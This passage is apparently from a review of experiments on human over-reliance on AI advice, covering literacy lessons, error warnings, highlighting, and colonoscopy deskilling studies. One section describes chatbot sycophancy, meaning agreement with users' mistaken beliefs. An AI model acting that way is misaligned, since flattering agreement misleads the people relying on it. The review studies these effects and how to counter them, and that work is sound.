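Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other only described ChatGPT in general terms. The students then worked on eight math puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

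| | Full lesson | General description |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers | 51% | 44% |
| Rejected correct answers | 37% | 19% |
| Discernment (d') | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

(The last two rows follow from the average rejection rates.)

The lesson made students more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more correct answers and more wrong ones, but only the increase for correct answers was statistically significant. Because there were only 36 students, the true effects could be quite different. The researchers also excluded five people who had rushed through the full lesson, which probably made the lesson look more effective than it was.

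Many students who rejected a wrong answer don't seem to have known why it was wrong. After the 69 rejections, students picked the right answer from the four remaining options 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with earlier experiments, including one in which a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in such experiments differently from how they trust a chatbot.

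A longer course may do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* evaluated a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, where students learned how chatbots fail and practiced evaluating and improving chatbot answers. Two days later, 76 students who had attended and 40 other students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

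| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was in follow-up questions. Students who attended the workshop were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones (d' of 0.53, compared with 0.28 for those who did not). The researchers suggest that the workshop mostly helped students act on problems they had noticed. However, d' here measures how well students judged prompts, and a student who can spot a vague question may still miss a wrong answer. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability.

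People's reports of what they learned are a poor substitute for a test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played a language model in training rated their AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group did, but that study was about resisting persuasion, not finding errors. The Estonian students also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works after the full lesson, although it hadn't improved their decisions.

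### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The students had little expertise and only brief lessons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

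| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20) and correct top diagnoses by 18 points (10 to 27).

These averages understate the harm in the cases with errors, because half of the cases in the second column had good advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, doctors with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three, a drop of almost 30 points. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

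The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Without it, doctors might have been right on only 40% of the flawed cases, which would make the course very valuable, or they might have been right on 62%, the same as the trained doctors. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice.

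### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A warning takes seconds instead of hours, and researchers can easily assign it at random. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 university students classify images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, which only required judging whether each sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The supposed AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

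One group learned at the start that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. Everyone later classified more samples without the AI.

| What the group was told | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally close samples where the AI was right | Errors on the AI's problem samples, after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
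| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

The warning reduced errors where the AI was wrong and didn't clearly hurt accuracy where it was right, so it doesn't seem to have made the students distrust all of the AI's answers. But it can't have taught them much about tissue samples. They had already learned the rule and could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture. The warning probably led them to check more often, and looking carefully was enough to catch errors.

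Students who received no figure followed the AI's mistakes more as the task went on, while the group told "20% wrong" stayed cautious. These two groups showed a statistically significant difference only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the wording matters is weak.

Knowing roughly how often an AI fails isn't enough to identify which of its answers are wrong. Students who received no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% when the true rate was 17%, but they accepted more of its mistakes than the other groups.

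In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without AI. People with AI made more errors than that group, even after a warning.

These results are more encouraging than those of Peters and Scharlau, whose instruction to stay skeptical hardly changed how people sorted images and helped in only one of four experiments. One reason may be that even their neutral instructions mentioned that the AI could make errors, so both groups had a mild warning. Their images were also harder to classify, and looking again doesn't help much if people can't tell what an image shows.

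### Lessons about one kind of failure

Unlike a general warning, a lesson about a particular failure can show people where to look for errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested lessons about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what the user believes even when it is wrong. Sixty people completed survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. The lesson was either general or focused on sycophancy.

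The training improved the AI's advice, which copied fewer of the users' own mistakes, but that is different from catching errors in advice the AI has already given. Errors still spread through the conversations, and the researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough. Because everyone had some training, practice could also explain part of the change from before to after.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for novices because they have more mistaken beliefs for a chatbot to repeat, and they may take its agreement as confirmation. A lesson can teach them to ask for an answer before giving their own opinion, which requires no subject knowledge.

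Other failures are harder to teach in this way. Anyone who learns that chatbots invent citations can search for each one, but someone who learns that they draw bad inferences from correct figures still has to recognize a bad inference. A checklist helped the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, but they were reading answers about their own papers, and a novice might be unable to answer the checklist's questions.

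### Practice with feedback

People who practice on a mix of right and wrong output, and are then told which was which, can learn when their suspicions were justified. This could help them tell right output from wrong in a way that a warning can't. But feedback can teach people only how far to trust a particular chatbot, not how to find its errors, as seems to have happened in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

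The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after feedback, but the study had no comparison group. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms.

Medical schools have started trying this kind of exercise. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To show that practice works, a trial would need to compare people who receive feedback with people who do the same exercises without it. It would also need to test both groups on new errors and new correct answers, since people could otherwise do well by remembering the exercises.

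### Highlighting possible errors

Companies can also help people while they are reading. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an experiment in which Accenture, a consulting firm, worked with MIT to highlight parts of ChatGPT's text. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

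Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use any sources. They all received draft text from ChatGPT, shown at random in one of three forms. The first had no highlighting. The second marked statements that might be false in orange and listed missing information in blue. The third also used purple to mark text that was probably correct.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct text |
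|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | n/a | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | n/a | Not significant | 61% |

The group without highlighting also missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second. For every 10 errors that people with highlighting missed, people without it missed about 13 in the first summary and 11 in the second.

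The effect on omissions is larger and more interesting, because omissions are especially hard to notice. The tool compared the draft with the original prompt and listed what was missing, so people didn't have to remember it. Marking the correct text as well took more time and brought no clear benefit. But each group had only about 47 people, so the errors-and-omissions version could also have slowed people down somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

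The account in MIT Sloan Management Review gives no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how often people removed true statements. The tool was also hypothetical, and people had helped choose what it highlighted. A real tool would probably make more mistakes.

The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted but don't report separately how often people caught them. That rate could have shown whether the colors made people more careful in general or only drew their attention to the marked lines. The difference matters for any tool that catches only some errors, because readers may treat the unmarked text as safe.

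All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, quotes Renée Richardson Gosline, one of the researchers, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. But the groups may also have been right, since the highlighting may have pointed out errors without teaching anyone how to find others. Gosline's broader advice to build such aids into the work, instead of leaving individuals to solve the problem, makes sense under either interpretation.

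### When aids make people reject good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured responses to both right and wrong advice. They randomly assigned 400 people in the US to see GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms. Participants answered two logic problems from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or candies in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again. The table shows the results for the logic problems when the advice differed from a person's first answer.

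| Form of advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Answer with a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Answer with uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

People who saw highlighting rejected more wrong advice than people who saw the reminder, but they also rejected far more correct advice, and their discernment hardly changed. Highlighting can help only as far as it marks the passages that contain errors. In this experiment, it marked words to which the model had given a low probability, and a word in a true statement can have a low probability because the statement could be phrased in other ways. At Accenture, it marked statements that the researchers had reason to doubt.

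The reminder is the only aid that seems to have improved discernment, but the evidence for it is thin. Each person answered only two logic problems, the result was barely significant, and the researchers made about a dozen such comparisons. The reminder didn't clearly improve discernment on the jars. People also didn't realize when they had made a bad choice. Across all forms of advice for the logic problems, their confidence rose more after they chose wrongly whether to follow the AI than after they chose correctly.

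Links to sources look more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a colored word, which only warns readers of a possible error, a source or a contradiction gives them something to check.

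### Who benefits, and for how long

None of these trials gave experts and novices the same training and compared the results. Bo and colleagues avoided questions that required specialist knowledge, and the doctors and Accenture's researchers were all professionals. Comparing the doctors with the Estonian students wouldn't help, because the two groups faced different errors and had different training.

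Experts would probably gain more from a warning, because they already have the knowledge to recognize many errors and may only need a reason to use it, as the students with the tissue samples did. Novices would need either the missing knowledge or a way to check without it, such as a link to a source. But the Pakistani doctors had professional knowledge and had taken a course on AI's limitations, and flawed advice still lowered their scores considerably.

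There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. The Estonian students solved their puzzles right after reading, and Vicente and Matute's participants did everything in one session. The French workshop had a two-day gap, which shows only that a change in behavior can last that long. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

Lessons about how AI fails can also go out of date. Someone who learned in 2024 to look for invented citations isn't specially prepared to catch a bad inference like GPT-6 Astra's in Epoch AI's tests. General habits, such as opening the source or asking how a number was produced, should carry over to new models better than a list of known failures, but none of these trials tested people on a newer model than the one they had learned about.

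Old warnings can become harmful as models improve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. If 20 outputs in 100 are wrong, the reviewer catches 16 errors and raises eight false alarms. If a new model gets only two in 100 wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer will raise about six false alarms for every error caught.

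## Do novices who learn with AI become able to check it?

Most of the experts in the experiments so far presumably learned their fields before chatbots existed. People starting out now may do much of their early work with AI, and experts may stop practicing whatever it does for them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, argues that trainees who learn only with AI may never gain the skill to recognize its mistakes. It adds that there is no direct evidence of this in that profession.

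Learning with AI could also help beginners become able to check it. A beginner with a chatbot can see dozens of finished examples in a day and ask for an explanation of each one, and education researchers have found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving problems alone. But textbook solutions are nearly always right, whereas a beginner who studies a chatbot's wrong answer may learn the mistake.

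Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out what they have learned. For example, the BCG consultants who did data science with ChatGPT lost their new technical abilities when they no longer had access to it.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want the result.

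Participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), reading code, and the ideas behind Trio.

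Anthropic gives average scores of 50% for people who had used AI and 67% for the rest, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members never finished the second task, which everyone with AI completed.

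The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which come closest to checking an AI's code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which may have taught them what Trio errors look like. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, and only some of the 14 questions were about debugging. A quiz also can't measure whether someone would decide to check code that seems to work.

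Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were novices only in Trio. The AI group scored lower at every level of coding experience, though only four people had coded for less than four years. Someone learning to program for the first time would have less general programming knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much AI would help or harm them.

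Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
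| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. So at least some people can learn while using AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The people in the last row had the assistant check their code, and they learned the least. They may have turned to the assistant because they were already struggling.

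Shen and Tamkin's study doesn't show that AI makes its users slower or dumber, though Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people were treating it as proof of both. The AI group was slightly faster, and the quiz measured what people remembered about one library a few minutes after using it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of learners practice differently from earlier ones. It acknowledges that its own data can't show that AI caused the change and cites Shen and Tamkin for the causal link, though one short quiz is weak evidence for it.

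### Students looking for flaws in requirements

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the whole task was to find errors. Before programmers build software, someone writes down what it has to do, and an inspector checks this document for requirements that are vague or contradict each other. The inspectors were 34 computer engineering students in Florence who had received a lesson on the method and a list of nine types of flaw. They inspected requirements for the video game Arkanoid in one session and for Snake a week later. Each document had about 40 requirements, roughly half of them flawed. One group could use ChatGPT only in the first session, and the other only in the second.

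The researchers scored detection with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a student finds 12 of 21 flaws and also flags eight sound requirements. With 12 hits, eight false alarms and nine misses, F1 is 24/41, or 0.59. (The study calculated F1 for each type of flaw and averaged the results.)

F1 scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, although the ranges of plausible values for the two conditions overlapped. ChatGPT didn't noticeably save time either. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it isn't clear whether students with ChatGPT missed more flaws or objected to more requirements that were sound.

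The researchers also report that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with 6% or 7% for those who started with it. They conclude that using AI from the beginning may slow down learning.

This second finding is weaker than it looks because the groups swapped conditions. If the group that started without ChatGPT went from 50 to 62 and the other group went from 48 to 55, scores would average 55 with ChatGPT (62 and 48) and 52.5 without it (50 and 55). ChatGPT would seem to help, which is the opposite of the study's main result. The published gains therefore can't be simple averages. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for ChatGPT use, and with only two groups and two sessions, the model has very little information for separating ChatGPT's immediate effect from its effect on learning. A clearer test would give ChatGPT to half of the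 students in the first session and to none in the second.

The students checked documents that people, not an AI, had written and seeded with flaws. Spotting two requirements that contradict each other probably takes much the same skill either way, but the task didn't test whether the students would trust an AI's document more than a person's.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

The main evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths without the software is presumably less likely to notice one that it fails to mark.

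Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. They averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

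Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The drop was largest in the clinics that started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be chance, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

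The results with the software switched on are another reason for doubt. With it on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier (though not significantly so after adjustment). Randomized trials usually find that this software increases detection. Either the doctors had become less attentive whether the software was on or off, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop in detection without AI after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

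A letter with the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepts the drop but describes it as "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds growths, doctors may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. This shift would be harmless until the software failed or misled them. In reply, Budzyń and two coauthors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. As of October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI.

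### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

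| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate in the last phase between about 23% and 31%, so a loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

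Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, which fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring about novices. On average, the less experienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and doctors early in their careers would normally improve over that time. A flat result could mean that AI had no effect or that it slowed their learning. The trial doesn't show which, because no similar doctors worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

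A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years, 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In procedures without AI, doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, and those who found few stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't erode skill, but acknowledges that the study took place at one center, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team. (The editorial also says that the drop in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study had no inexperienced ones.)

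Two researchers interpret the Japanese data differently in a 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer when the AI was off. The researchers suggest that the software draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's overall detection rate could hold steady while they got worse at noticing dangerous growths. But the study didn't assign patients to AI at random, so the group without it may have included more patients with serious disease.

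### Learning from the AI's alerts

The strongest evidence that learning with AI helps also comes from colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI alerts with three who had trained without them. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, the doctors who had trained with alerts found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

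The researchers think the trainees learned to look more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts. The AI-trained doctors seemed to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, but inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

The difference in adenoma detection could easily come from variation between doctors, though with 6,000 patients it is far too large to be chance variation between patients. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors' detection rates ranged from 22% to 46% before they used AI. With a range that wide, one strong doctor in a group of three could produce a gap of five points.

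If alerts do teach, it may be because trainees soon find out whether each one was right. They can inspect the marked spot immediately, and a laboratory later examines what they remove. Someone who reads a hundred market reports from a chatbot may never learn which ones contained a bad inference. Without that information, they can learn what a report usually looks like and still be unable to recognize a wrong one.

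### Practicing without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and measure performance with and without it separately. This could preserve the ability to do the task alone, which is only part of being able to check an AI. None of these studies tested people who had learned with AI on a new mix of right and wrong AI output and measured how much of each they flagged. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions and the requirements inspection came closest, but the questions were asked minutes after the lesson and the inspection took place a week after the first session. The colonoscopy studies lasted from months to years, but they tested whether doctors could find growths, not whether they could tell a good alert from a bad one.

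Shen and Tamkin also expect people to learn less from coding agents than from a chat assistant, because an agent doesn't require them to think through each question. They didn't test this, and their assistant was already an old model when the paper appeared.

Getting people to practice without AI may be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to make sure nobody cheated. Those participants were paid and had little reason to care about Trio, so trainees who need a skill for their careers might be more willing to practice without AI.
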